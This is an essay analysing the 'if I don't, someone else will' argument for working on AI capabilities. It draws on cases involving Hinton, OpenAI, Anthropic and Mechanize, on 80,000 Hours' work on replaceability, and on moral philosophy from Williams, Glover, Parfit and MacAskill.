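# The "if I don't, someone else will" argument for working on AI capabilities

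## What does the argument say, and who has used it?

"If I don't, someone else will" is an argument for taking part in work that may do harm, because others will do it anyway. People who expect advanced artificial intelligence to be dangerous have used this argument to explain why they still build it. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies today's AI, gave a short version in May 2023. He had just left Google after more than a decade so that he could speak freely about the risks, and he told the *New York Times* that part of him regretted his life's work. He said he consoled himself with "the normal excuse: If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have."

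The dispute is about capabilities work, meaning work whose main effect is to make AI systems more powerful, or to help a company that does so. Safety work aims mainly to reduce the chance that AI causes a catastrophe. The distinction is not always clear. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) counts anything that makes AI "generally better at any sort of task" as capabilities research. It also mentions a debate among safety researchers about reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's judgements of their answers. This technique makes models both better behaved and more commercially valuable, and Anthropic counts it as safety research. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, is one of the frontier AI companies, the few that build the most capable models of their time; OpenAI and Google are others. Critics of capabilities work worry most that it shortens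 timelines, the estimates of how long it will take to develop AI that transforms the world.

### The steps of the argument

Written out in full, the reasoning goes like this:

1. Powerful AI is coming whether or not I help to build it.
2. If I stay out, a substitute (another engineer, or another company) will do my share of the work.
3. The substitute would be no more careful about safety than I am.
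4. So my taking part does no harm, and if I am the more careful of the two, it does some good.

The conclusion is about counterfactual impact, which is the difference between what happens if you act and what would have happened if you had not. Suppose an engineer joins a laboratory, and that without her another engineer, equally skilled and cautious, would have started the same job on the same day. The outcome is the same either way, so her counterfactual impact is zero, however dangerous the laboratory's work is. If the other engineer would have been more reckless, her impact is positive. But if she is much more skilled, the work goes faster with her, and her net impact may be negative even though she is as careful as anyone.

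That last case shows that the claim that powerful AI is coming differs from the claim that a substitute will do the work. A technology that is bound to come eventually may still come later without a particular group's help. Suppose transformative AI arrives in 2035 with a group's help and would have arrived in 2037 without it. The group has removed two years in which other people could have studied the technology, passed laws about it or prepared for its effects. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, uses the name "inevitabilism" for the habit of arguing that because a technology is bound to come, one may as well hasten it.

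Whether two years matter depends on what people would do with them, and some who use the argument think extra time would be valuable. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it might prefer a transition "taking place over centuries rather than years or decades". To justify capabilities work, anyone who holds that view needs to show more than that advanced AI is inevitable. They also need to show that their own work makes little difference to when it arrives, or that the work's benefits outweigh the lost time.

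### Hinton's excuse

Hinton drew the most modest conclusion from the argument. Looking back on work he had already done, he claimed only that he had made things no worse, not that he had done the work more safely than his replacement would have.

The argument was not Hinton's reason for doing the work, either. For most of his career he thought that machines cleverer than people were "30 to 50 years or even longer away", so he seemed to have little to excuse. When the philosopher Nick Bostrom had earlier asked him why he continued research whose results he feared, Hinton replied that he could give "the usual arguments" but that in truth "the prospect of discovery is too sweet". He was echoing Robert Oppenheimer, who led the American effort to build the atomic bomb.

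The claim that someone else would have done the work also fits Hinton poorly. He took up neural networks as a graduate student in Edinburgh in 1972, when few researchers believed in them, and stayed with them for decades. Because the field was unfashionable, few others were ready to take his place. In 2012 he and two students, Ilya Sutskever and Alex Krizhevsky, built a network that learned to recognise common objects by analysing thousands of photographs. Google paid $44 million for the company the three of them started, and Sutskever later became chief scientist at OpenAI. Someone else might well have done the same work eventually, but the excuse doesn't specify how much later. An engineer applying today to a company with a long queue of candidates can use the excuse with far more justification than Hinton could.

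### Better us than them

Company founders have used the argument to decide what to do next, and for that purpose it has to give them a reason to act, not just clear them of blame. On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, then head of the start-up incubator Y Combinator, sent Elon Musk an email that later became public through Musk's litigation against OpenAI. As quoted in the complaint in *Elon Musk v. Samuel Altman* (2024), Altman had been wondering "whether it's possible to stop humanity from developing AI" and thought that "the answer is almost definitely not". In that case, he wrote, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". The complaint leaves out the word "anyway" from Altman's condition, which reads "If it's going to happen anyway" in the fuller text in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*. The omitted word expresses the first step of the argument, that AI will be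 developed regardless.

Altman proposed a "Manhattan Project" for AI, in which a non-profit would hold the technology for the world and the people who built it would get start-up-like pay. He added that the project would comply with and aggressively support all regulation. Musk replied, "Probably worth a conversation." OpenAI launched that December.

The email gives no reason for thinking that Google would be the more dangerous developer, but Altman's later statements give two. In November 2015, according to emails published by OpenAI, he told Musk that the bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might compromise the safety of humanity. At the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit, Altman testified that the founders "didn't think AGI could be under the control of any one person" (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). AGI, or artificial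 general intelligence, is AI that can do a wide variety of tasks, as people can. The promised bylaw was about caution and the testimony was about who should hold power, so a company could meet one standard and fail the other. The jury found that Musk had sued too late.

Altman's proposal also differs from the engineer's case. An engineer who takes a job keeps another applicant from getting it, but OpenAI's founding did not end Google's project. The right comparison is between a world with Google's project and a world with both that project and a well-funded rival trying to get there "first", which the rival can hardly do without moving fast. A founder may still be right that the second world is better, but "someone else would have done it" cannot show that, because Google's project continues in both worlds.

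OpenAI began as an alternative to Google, and Anthropic's founders, several of whom had led the training of OpenAI's GPT-3 model, soon started an alternative to OpenAI. In *Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic uses to train its models, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) concede that the company occupies "a peculiar position", since it regards AI as potentially one of the most dangerous technologies in history and develops it anyway. They call this "a calculated bet" and argue that if powerful AI is "coming regardless", it is "better to have safety-focused labs at the frontier" than to leave the frontier to developers who care less about safety. They add that commercial success is central to the mission, because it pays for research on frontier models and gives the company more influence over policy and industry norms.

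This statement is more careful than Altman's. Anthropic treats the inevitability of AI as a condition, and by calling its decision a "bet" it admits that it could lose. It has also acted as though its own work affects the pace of AI progress. In 2023 it said that it generally did not publish its capabilities research because it did not want to speed up progress, and that after training the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022, it had chosen to use the model for safety research before offering it to the public. A company that thought itself fully replaceable would have had no reason to hold back. Anthropic's case therefore rests on the good it expects to do at the frontier, including safety research that it believes only large models make possible, and it accepts that speeding up AI progress is a drawback.

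The start-up Mechanize makes the founder's version of the argument without the concern for safety. Tamay Besiroglu, one of its founders, had earlier co-founded the research group Epoch AI. He announced Mechanize in April 2025 with the aim of automating all work, and *A tech founder is getting skewered online* (Dyos, 2025) describes the mockery that followed. In *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025), published that October, he and his partners compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley. They argue that AI that replaces human workers will come, and that "the only real choice is whether to hasten this technological revolution ourselves" or wait for others to start it.

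Barnett and colleagues rely mostly on cases of simultaneous invention. Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult independently found the same process for smelting aluminium in 1886, and lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. Such cases support the idea that an invention seldom depends on one inventor. They are weaker evidence about whether a deliberate attempt could slow a technology down, and Barnett and colleagues accept that it might. They write that barriers "will only delay the inevitable", and that delay or regulation "may be possible" even for a technology that nobody can forgo. They estimate that the computing power needed to train a model like GPT-4 became available around 2020. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022, and Barnett and colleagues cite the gap as a sign of how quickly invention follows opportunity. But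 to someone who expects transformative AI within a decade, two years is a large share of the time remaining.

The founders can make this concession without weakening their case because they want full automation soon. In *How to fully automate software engineering*, Mechanize describes a coming shortage of realistic environments in which AI models can practise tasks, and says its immediate goal is "to remove this bottleneck and accelerate progress toward a fully automated ...". If there is a bottleneck, the date of full automation depends on when somebody removes it. Mechanize can say so consistently, but a person who fears the technology cannot use the same reasoning.

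### A job that someone will take anyway

An employee makes a smaller claim than a founder. If I refuse a job at a frontier AI company, the employee argues, the company will hire someone about as competent and probably less worried about catastrophe, so the company will be slightly safer if I accept. Some participants in debates on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, extend this argument from safety posts to capabilities posts. They reason that colleagues can more easily dismiss a warning from the safety team, whose job is to raise concerns, than one from an engineer who builds the models.

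Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and joined Anthropic in 2025, made a broader form of the argument in a podcast interview with Robert Wiblin recorded in July 2025. Karnofsky said many people think it is inherently unethical to work at a company that races to build AI. He thinks they picture developers who would all like to slow down and are speeding up only because they fear one another. In his view, most developers simply want to win. Some do not believe in the risks, and others may not mind them. He argued that if Anthropic withdrew, its rivals would be delighted and would find recruiting easier.

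He then considered a harder case, in which everyone in the world who shares his fears stays away from AI companies. He guessed that the result would be "a slight slowing down, but not a large slowing down", because other people would quickly take the investment and much of the talent. All else equal, he would like things to move more slowly, but he thought this way of slowing them would be bad on balance.

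Karnofsky says that his side's work speeds things up slightly and that the benefits are greater. This weighs harm against benefit, so it is not strictly a claim that someone else would do the same work. The estimate of "slight" is his judgement, with no calculation behind it, and, as Wiblin points out, he has a large financial interest in the company through his wife, who is its president and one of its founders. The estimate also applies only to the present. Karnofsky says there are "plenty of players now", which may well be true, but those players include OpenAI and Anthropic, both of which people worried about AI helped to start. Their entry made it easier for the next recruit to argue that someone else would do the work.

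### The surgeon and the replaceable job

Effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and careful reasoning to do as much good as possible, has a history of judging a job by what would happen if you didn't take it. This was an early theme at 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that advises people on doing good with their careers. Replaceability is the degree to which someone else would do the same work if you did not. 80,000 Hours' *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), by co-founder Benjamin Todd, restates the organisation's standard example of a surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations. If she had chosen another career, someone else would probably have taken the post and saved many of the same patients. Her true impact is therefore the difference between the two surgeons' results, rather than the 100 lives she seems to have saved.

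Todd and his colleagues used the example mainly to correct inflated estimates of how much good a doctor or charity worker does. It also supported "earning to give", taking a well-paid job to donate much of the salary. Someone else would have done the job, but probably would not have given the money away. By the same reasoning, if a substitute would have saved most of the surgeon's patients, a substitute would also have done most of the damage done by someone in a harmful trade. Todd acknowledged in 2015 that 80,000 Hours had sometimes drawn that conclusion and used replaceability as "a partial defence of taking potentially harmful jobs". He also acknowledged that it had sometimes suggested that a person's direct impact was typically close to zero.

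He apologised for the oversimplification and for taking so long to correct it. He still thought that your true impact is usually smaller than it looks, but nobody could say in general how much smaller. If it is half as large, a job that seems to do great harm still does great harm. An employer may find no one else suitable at the salary on offer. The person who gets the job was presumably the best candidate, and may be much better than the runner-up.

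Todd's remaining reason is that the candidate who loses the job does something else, which he called a "complicated ripple effect" in the case of charities competing for staff. This matters particularly for AI. In a hospital or a charity, the effect may be good, since the runner-up can do good elsewhere. But a machine-learning engineer turned away by one frontier company may join another, and then both that engineer and the one hired instead are doing capabilities work. More recently, 80,000 Hours has called work at a leading AI laboratory an important option to consider, while warning of "substantial harm in some cases" and of roles that people should probably avoid.

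## Would the work be done anyway, and as soon?

### One hire

Frontier AI companies have far more applicants than jobs, and some applicants conclude that their decision changes nothing. 80,000 Hours rejects this conclusion in *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023). It repeats Todd's point that whoever gets the offer is probably better at the job than the runner-up, and so would do more harm if the work is harmful. It also notes that the companies pay high salaries and hire fast, which suggests that they are short of talented people, and that more work gets done when the supply of talent grows. 80,000 Hours adds that replaceability is usually too hard to model to be given much weight, and that common sense is against doing harmful work even if someone else would do it.

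A company can have many applicants and still be short of talent if few of them meet its standard. In 2015, 80,000 Hours suggested asking the employer what it would do if it could not hire you.

In *What does economics tell us about replaceability?* (80,000 Hours, 2014), the economist Rossa O'Keeffe-O'Donovan asked how many extra jobs of a given kind are created, on average, when one more person becomes willing to do that work. In the textbook model, the newcomer lowers the wage very slightly, so employers hire a few more people and some workers leave for other fields. If a given fall in the wage creates *d* jobs and causes *s* workers to leave, the newcomer adds *d*/(*d* + *s*) jobs. This number is always between zero and one, and it is a half when employers and workers respond equally strongly.

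O'Keeffe-O'Donovan accepts that most employers would ignore a wage change of a fraction of a cent, but an employer who has ignored many such changes eventually adjusts. If 1,000 newcomers would together create 500 jobs, each creates half a job on average, although many make no difference.

The answer varies widely between fields. O'Keeffe-O'Donovan estimates how many jobs a field gains when one more person enters it. He puts the gain close to zero where a profession caps the number of posts, as with training places for British barristers. He expects a gain of less than half a job in banking and consultancy, where people can easily take their skills elsewhere, and nearly a whole job in highly specialised work, where employers take anyone good enough. He gave no figure for AI research, and economists seldom have the data to estimate one for a single industry. A senior research post at a frontier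 company probably resembles the specialised case, while a general software job there is closer to banking. His method also counts jobs rather than results. If a company is short of computer chips, an extra researcher who has to share them adds less than the previous one did.

How much your joining adds depends on what the runner-up does next, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose you would produce 1.0 units of capabilities work a year and the runner-up would produce 0.9. If the number of jobs in the field is fixed and the runner-up leaves the field, your joining adds 0.1. If the runner-up instead takes a post from a weaker candidate, who takes one from someone weaker still, you add the gap between yourself and the person at the end of the chain who is left without a job in the field, which might be 0.4. Now suppose the runner-up has a 70% chance of getting a job at a rival company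 that has room to grow. With you in the field, the expected total is 1.0 plus 70% of 0.9, or 1.63. Without you it is 0.9, so your joining adds 0.73, more than seven times as much as in the first case.

To convert this into time, suppose the field has 5,000 researchers and transformative AI is five years away. Suppose too that 1% more researchers would make progress only 0.5% faster, because people duplicate one another's work and compete for the same chips. Adding 0.1 of a researcher then brings the date forward by about 26 minutes, and adding 0.73 by about 3.2 hours.

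Even three hours can matter here because the possible harm is so large. Suppose, again for illustration, that each extra year of preparation would lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills all eight billion people by one percentage point. Multiplying the change in probability by the number of deaths, losing 3.2 hours of preparation would cause about 29,000 deaths in expectation, and losing 26 minutes would cause about 4,000. The same calculation applies to any good the person does. An employee whose safety work lowered the chance of that catastrophe by one in 100,000 would save 80,000 lives in expectation, which is more than either loss. A small effect on timelines therefore isn't enough to justify the job without also counting the benefits, which may be just as hard to estimate.

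Some jobs also speed up AI progress far more than others. In 2024, 80,000 Hours judged that training larger models on more data does most to bring transformative AI closer. It expected fine-tuning and building applications to do less, although good products attract investment that pays for faster progress later. Since then, companies have made large gains by applying reinforcement learning after the main training run, so an engineer can no longer assume that improving an already trained model won't bring transformative AI closer.

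### When a few people drive progress

The example treats researchers as roughly interchangeable, and experts disagree about whether they are. In 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous advice*, a collection of replies from 11 unnamed experts, one notes that around 6,000 authors attended the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2021, so one more researcher is an increase of 1 in 6,000. Because billions of dollars already draw people into capabilities work, this expert thinks a newcomer who worries about AI risk would barely change its pace, and could do more good by learning the field and shaping its norms. The expert adds that the argument does not apply to large companies or funders, and that it depends on a belief that shorter timelines today reduce safety only slightly.

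Another contributor says that AI has "an extreme concentration of talent", and that top researchers and engineers single-handedly produce large amounts of the total progress. If so, 1 in 6,000 is the wrong figure for the people frontier companies most want to hire, because a share of people equals a share of progress only if everyone contributes equally. Conference attendance is also a poor guide to the number of people working on frontier models, which is surely smaller.

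Suppose the top 50 people in the invented field of 5,000 produce half of the progress. Each of them then does the work of 50 average researchers, and each of the other 4,950 does about half the work of an average one. If one of the top 50 displaces someone 10% less productive, who leaves the field, the date moves by about 22 hours, compared with 26 minutes for an average researcher. If the only available substitute is one of the 4,950, the date moves by about nine days.

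In 2025 Meta reportedly offered a few researchers packages worth more than $100 million each, which would make little sense if it could hire near-equals for an ordinary salary. But such offers mostly move people between companies. A researcher who leaves OpenAI for Meta may be worth the money to Meta, partly because OpenAI loses them, without speeding up the field as a whole. The pay is therefore good evidence that these researchers are hard to replace, but weaker evidence of how much later AI would arrive without them.

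AI systems also do a growing share of the leading companies' research, which affects both experts' estimates. A company that loses an ordinary engineer can hand more of the work to AI agents, so ordinary engineers are probably easier to replace than they were in 2021. The people who decide what the agents should try may be harder to replace, since each of their decisions directs more work. Because a better model can speed up research on the next one, a small head start could also grow over time. The example leaves out this compounding by assuming that progress responds to extra people at a constant rate.

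In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, the economists Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) followed the subfields of 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still doing research. They defined each subfield by the subject matter of a paper that the scientist had led in the last five years of life, which gave them 3,076 small subfields. They then compared the change in the number of papers in these subfields with the change in 31,142 matched subfields around similar scientists who had not died.

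After a star scientist died, papers by former collaborators fell by 20.7% relative to the comparison group, while papers by people who had never worked with the star rose by 8.6%. The total rose by about 5.2%, but this estimate is too imprecise to rule out no change. Within five years, the outsiders had fully made up for the collaborators' decline. Their increase was largest among the most heavily cited papers, so their work was not inferior. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders had been reluctant to challenge the star, and brought in ideas from elsewhere after the star's death.

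This seems to support the claim that someone else would do the work, although the newcomers did not publish more in total. They wrote the new papers instead of papers in other subfields, so one area recovered at the expense of others. That might not reassure someone worried only about frontier AI, because it means that a field can replace the researchers it loses with people from outside.

Applying the result to AI takes some caution. The median scientist in the study died at 61, by which time the subfield was well established. The study therefore shows what happens to an established subfield after such a death, but not how much later the subfield would have begun without its pioneers, which is what one would need to know about Hinton. Counts of papers also do not measure the speed of discovery. Azoulay and colleagues warn that insiders are more likely to take over where research needs expensive,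 specialised equipment, as frontier AI does, and they leave open whether their findings hold for industrial research. Unlike a scientist who dies, an AI researcher who quits a company tends to keep working, often for a rival.

### A whole company

A company is harder to replace than an employee. In the invented field, removing a company with a tenth of the researchers would push the date back by about three months, if none of them went to work elsewhere. But that estimate is based only on the number of researchers. It leaves out the company's choice of what to build, which its competitors might not have made.

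Vitalik Buterin raises three objections to inevitabilism, using Mechanize as his example. First, inevitabilists assume something like a perfectly liquid market, where another firm steps in as soon as one leaves. Some industries work that way, but a small number of people and companies make much of the progress in AI, so it would slow appreciably if one of them stopped. Second, inevitabilists overlook that one company's refusal can encourage others to refuse, at once or years later. Third, they treat hastening full automation and standing aside as the only options. A company could instead build tools that keep people involved, which would lengthen the period in which people and AI together do better than AI alone.

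The last objection holds even if full automation is inevitable, because it concerns what else the same people could do with their time. The point about setting an example is harder to test. Companies do imitate one another, but in the clearest cases they copy a success. Whether AI resembles a liquid market is an empirical question, and the best evidence comes from the companies founded with the help of people who were worried about AI.

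On LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, people have long argued over how much the founding of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind shortened the time to advanced AI. One participant guessed that without OpenAI, something like ChatGPT would have arrived three to seven years later, but stressed that this was a rough estimate. Another guessed "at least a few years".

Critics of the companies point out that competitors did little with ideas they already had. Google's researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. After OpenAI opened GPT-3 to outside developers in June 2020, Jeff Dean, then the head of Google's research division, urged his colleagues to pool their chips and train one giant model. Google's leaders did not agree until ChatGPT alarmed them more than two years later. Meta's leaders turned down researchers who wanted similar resources, and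 Chinese technology companies treated large language models as a sideline. OpenAI had planned GPT-3 for a Microsoft supercomputer with 10,000 advanced chips, when researchers considered a few dozen a lot. Some of its staff wanted to scale up more gradually, but Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, insisted on using all the chips at once.

Defenders reply that somebody would have scaled up language models eventually. They argue that starting later, when chips were cheaper, would have led to faster progress under leaders who did not care about the risk. They add that anyone who blames the AI safety movement for the companies should also credit it with the research and public concern it produced.

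These replies may show that founding the companies was good on balance, but they do not show that the companies were replaceable, and one defender conceded that releasing GPT-3 "clearly accelerated timelines". The evidence that the work would have come later without the company is strongest for OpenAI between 2018 and 2020, when hardly anyone else was willing to fund the same approach. It is weaker for Anthropic, which entered in 2021 when OpenAI was already ahead, although several of Anthropic's founders had helped OpenAI get ahead. It is weaker still for a company that starts today, when many others have money, chips and proof that the approach works.

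In late 2026 the best openly available models, which come from Chinese companies, are some months behind the strongest American ones. If the leaders stopped, progress could be delayed by more than those months, because the followers would catch up and then have to work out the next steps themselves. While they are behind, they know which approach works and can skip those that failed. They also read what the leaders publish, hire the leaders' staff, train models on the answers of the leaders' models, and point to the leaders' revenue when asking investors for money.

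Meta released OPT-175B, a model built to match GPT-3, in May 2022, almost two years after developers got access to GPT-3. Meta had OpenAI's published description to work from, so the gap shows how long copying took. Without GPT-3 as an example, Meta might have needed much longer to think of building such a model and persuade its executives to pay for it.

The lag between leaders and followers can also be too large an estimate of the delay if one company stops. If several companies are level at the front, the others will continue the work, perhaps with the help of its former staff. Holden Karnofsky's guess of "a slight slowing down" is about a larger withdrawal, by everyone who shares his fears, and the present lag neither confirms nor refutes it.

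### Slower now, faster later

A company that does bring the date forward may still have a defence. As 80,000 Hours explains, slowing down now could make progress faster and more dangerous later, because the supply of computing power may keep growing in the meantime. Researchers call the unused capacity a hardware overhang. If companies stopped training larger models for two years while the available computing power doubled each year, they could then make a fourfold jump in computing power at once, and nobody would have had time to study the models in between.

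One expert who replied to 80,000 Hours similarly argues that if companies already spend heavily on training, they have less room to raise spending suddenly when AI comes close to human ability. The world would then have systems nearly as capable as people for longer, which would give researchers something to test and institutions time to adapt. The expert still thinks work on the main bottlenecks to AGI is probably harmful on balance if its results become public, though not obviously so.

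The hardware version of the argument assumes that computing power would grow at much the same rate without an AI race. Critics on LessWrong reply that ChatGPT prompted much of the recent investment in chips, including by Nvidia and its suppliers. If slower AI progress also means fewer chips, a delay would lead to a smaller jump in AI capabilities later than the argument predicts.

The value of the trade also depends on how researchers will make AI safe. A longer period with advanced models could be worth an earlier date if they learn mainly by experimenting on such models, but probably not if they need years of theory first. Another expert imagines a problem that would take 20 years to solve without AGI to study and 10 years with it, in a world that would survive for only five years after AGI's invention. Five years of study with AGI would solve half the problem. Researchers would need ten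 years beforehand to solve the other half, so on these numbers AGI would have to be at least ten years away.

Anyone who defends a company with the overhang argument can't also claim that advanced models would have arrived just as soon without its work. The supposed benefit comes from having those models earlier, so the defence needs evidence that people used the earlier start to make AI safer.

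## If someone else would do it, is it all right to do it?

### George and the weapons laboratory

Suppose it is true that if you refuse some harmful work, someone else will do it just as soon. Philosophers often discuss this situation using an example from Bernard Williams's part of *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973). George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and cannot find work. His health is poor, and his wife's job strains a family with small children. An older chemist offers to get him a post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George says he can't accept, because he opposes such weapons. The older man replies that the laboratory will carry on without George, and that the post will go to a man with no such scruples, who would push the research faster.

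A utilitarian, who judges acts by how much they add to everyone's well-being, would tell George to take the job, because his family would be better off and the research would go more slowly. Williams thinks a utilitarian would find this answer obvious, but he believes it is wrong.

Williams argues that if only outcomes matter, George is as responsible for what the keener chemist does in his place as for what he does himself, because he could have prevented it. Williams thinks this leaves out the idea that "each of us is specially responsible for what he does". George would also have to treat a cause he has built his life around as one preference among many, and drop it whenever other people's plans meant that doing so would lead to a better outcome. Williams calls this "an attack on his integrity", meaning that it cuts a person's actions off from what he cares about most.

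Williams thinks consequences can sometimes outweigh integrity. In his other example, a traveller called Jim meets soldiers who are about to shoot twenty captives. The captain offers to free nineteen if Jim shoots one himself. Williams thinks the utilitarian is probably right that Jim should shoot, though not obviously so. He gives no rule for telling the two cases apart, but he suggests it may matter that Jim can see the people he would save.

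An engineer considering a job at a frontier AI company has something in common with both men. An enormous number of lives may be at risk, but they are as remote as the victims of George's weapons. She also knows far less than either man about what will happen if she refuses, because Williams stipulates the outcomes in their cases.

### What the excuse leaves out

The philosopher Jonathan Glover discussed the weapons scientist's excuse in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). He pointed out that it would also excuse hired killers and supervisors of gas chambers, since somebody will always take those jobs. Glover still believed that an act's consequences determine whether it is right, so he looked for consequences that the excuse leaves out.

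Glover began with people who say their own contribution is too small to matter. In his example, a hundred armed bandits raid a village, and each eats one villager's lunch of a hundred beans. The next week they feel guilty, so each bandit takes a single bean from every plate instead. No villager can notice the loss of one bean, so the bandits leave believing they have harmed nobody, although the villagers are as hungry as before. Glover concluded that if a hundred similar acts together do a noticeable harm, each person has done a hundredth of it. The same reasoning applies to an engineer who brings transformative AI forward by only a few minutes.

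A person who says "someone else will" makes a different claim, that refusing would change nothing. People usually reply by asking what would happen if everyone did the same. Glover, drawing on the philosopher David Lyons, thought this didn't help, because the fair question is what would happen if everyone took such a job *when an equally good candidate would otherwise take it*, and the answer is still that nothing would change.

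Glover put more weight on side effects. A scientist who turns down the weapons job can look for more useful research, which the other applicants probably would not do. His refusal may make colleagues think a little less of weapons work, whereas a disappointed applicant will only complain about the job market. He can also campaign against the research without looking like a hypocrite. If he takes the job and works as slowly as he dares, he must constantly deceive his employer, and Glover doubted that people can keep such dishonesty to one part of their lives. One refusal can also encourage another, an effect Glover called a spiral.

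Glover admitted that these side effects will not always be large enough to justify refusing. An unknown scientist with a large family and no other offers might do best to take the job, and George nearly fits that description. Side effects probably matter more in AI. Prominent researchers know one another, and companies compete for them, so others notice when one refuses. When Hinton left Google, the *New York Times* reported his warnings.

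Glover also replied to Williams that people who refuse in order to keep their own hands clean may be making others suffer for it. He recalled a story from *The Brothers Karamazov* about a wicked old woman in a lake of fire, whose one good deed was to give a beggar an onion. An angel tries to pull her out with the onion, but when other sinners cling to her, she kicks them away, shouting that the onion is hers, and it breaks. Glover granted that we often admire people who refuse on principle, but he thought we slip from admiring them into believing that they chose rightly, which is a separate question.

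### Harm that people do together

Glover and the utilitarian both ask what difference one person's act makes. Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) argues that this is sometimes the wrong question. Suppose two gunmen shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. Each gunman can truthfully say that the victim would have died anyway. If all that matters is the difference each one made, neither did anything wrong, although together they killed him. Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people, even if it makes nobody worse off by itself.

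Parfit made a similar argument about tiny effects. In his example, a thousand torturers each press a button that very slightly increases the pain of a thousand victims. No victim can feel the effect of a single press, but together the presses cause agony. Parfit thought each torturer acts as wrongly as if he had tortured one victim alone. Shrader-Frechette (1987) objected that probabilistic risk assessment is a better way to handle tiny effects on large numbers of people. The earlier estimate of expected deaths from a few lost minutes is such a calculation, and it doesn't depend on what a group does together. It doesn't help with the gunmen, however, because each of them makes exactly zero difference.

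Parfit accepted that replaceability can matter. In another of his examples, it takes four people to rescue a hundred trapped miners. You could be the fourth, but a fifth person is ready to take your place, and you could save ten other people elsewhere by yourself. Parfit thought you should save the ten, even though your share of the first rescue would be 25 lives, because then 110 people live instead of 100.

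His view of the gunmen applies more directly to companies than to job applicants. If two companies both train a model that could cause a catastrophe, both have acted, and neither can excuse itself by pointing to the other. But only one chemist takes the post in George's laboratory. The chemist who would otherwise have taken it has done nothing, so he and George have not harmed anyone together. George does join the laboratory's other staff, but if he slows their work, the group does less harm with him in it. So one could condemn both gunmen and still tell George to take the job.

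### Taking a harmful job to do good

In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, William MacAskill (2014) uses replaceability to defend some jobs that many people consider unethical. His example is Sophie, who wants to help others and could earn more at a petrochemical company than anywhere else. The company's emissions harm people all over the world. But if she refused the job, someone else would take it, so taking it adds nothing to the emissions, and she can give the extra money to charity. MacAskill argues that the people climate change will hurt most would all want her to accept, since they might gain and would lose nothing.

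In some jobs, who does the work affects who gets hurt. A trader who speculates in wheat may harm poor families whom her replacement would not have harmed. MacAskill thinks taking the job can still be the better choice if she does not intend the harm and her donations do far more good than harm. He compares it to bombing an arms factory in wartime, where saving 101 civilians would not justify killing 100 others as a side effect. He also rules out what he calls reprehensible careers, such as hit man or concentration camp guard.

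MacAskill grants for the sake of argument that George should refuse, but thinks few people are in his position. Many have no deep commitment against the job they are considering. Others misunderstand their own commitments. A climate campaigner might turn down Sophie's job because she hates oil companies, even though the salary could let her do more to limit climate change. Friedrich Engels worked for a capitalist firm, in a job he hated, to support Karl Marx's research, and MacAskill thinks this showed more integrity than refusing would have. Someone devoted to preventing an AI catastrophe could defend a job at a frontier company in the same way.

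The defence works only if Sophie does no more harm than her replacement would, or does enough good to make up for the extra harm. In AI, the runner-up for a job may join a rival, so an engineer can't assume that her own contribution is zero. MacAskill's other historical example, Oskar Schindler, shows how demanding the condition is. Schindler ran factories for the Nazis and used the money to save 1,200 Jews, but he also ran the factories badly on purpose. Anthropic can't copy that part of his plan, because the company relies on commercial success. A single engineer could work badly on purpose, but she would have to deceive her employer in the way Glover described.

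A post on the Oxford Uehiro Centre's blog warns that donors can feel wholly responsible for the good they do while sharing the blame for their industry's harm with everyone else in it. It quotes a Wall Street veteran as saying that, to undo the damage, the people who turned mortgages into securities would have to give charity "more than they have ever made." MacAskill could answer that one trader should count only the damage she adds, but Parfit's gunmen are a reason to doubt that this is always enough.

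80,000 Hours, which MacAskill co-founded, now gives more cautious advice than his paper. It says that taking a job whose direct effects are seriously harmful is a mistake in the vast majority of cases, even if the benefits seem greater. People easily overlook the damage to their character and reputation. They may also be wrong about ethics, so they should give some weight to the common view that it is wrong to harm some people to help others.

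In its 2015 correction, 80,000 Hours advised readers to challenge anyone who claims that a job has little impact because someone else would do it. It recommended asking instead whether the organisation does valuable work, whether the job suits you, and whether it builds career capital, meaning skills, contacts and reputation that let you do more good later. It also said that a person who suits a job well is probably not very replaceable. So the excuse that someone else would do it is weaker for an engineer with an unusual talent for capabilities work than for a mediocre one.

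### How the argument can make itself true

So far we have treated the substitute's behaviour as fixed. Between companies it often isn't, because each decides partly by guessing what the others will do. Suppose two laboratories, A and B, must each choose whether to stop building more powerful models or race to build them. In this table of invented payoffs, A's payoff comes first in each pair, and higher numbers are better.

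| | B stops | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A stops** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both laboratories do best when both stop. A does better by stopping if it expects B to stop (4 rather than 3), and by racing if it expects B to race (1 rather than 0). The same is true of B. Game theorists call this an assurance game, because each side will stop if it is sure the other will.

With these numbers, A should stop only if it thinks B is more than 50% likely to stop. This threshold is harder to meet with more rivals. Suppose A has five rivals, each independently 80% likely to stop, and the benefit of stopping is lost if even one of them races. The chance that all five stop is only 33%, so A should race even though each rival will probably stop.

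Suppose the head of each lab says, "If we don't build it, they will." Both labs race, so both predictions come true, and each lab can point to the other's new models as proof. But both end up with a payoff of 1 when they could have had 4. The new models only show what a rival does when it expects a race, and it might act differently if it expected everyone to stop.

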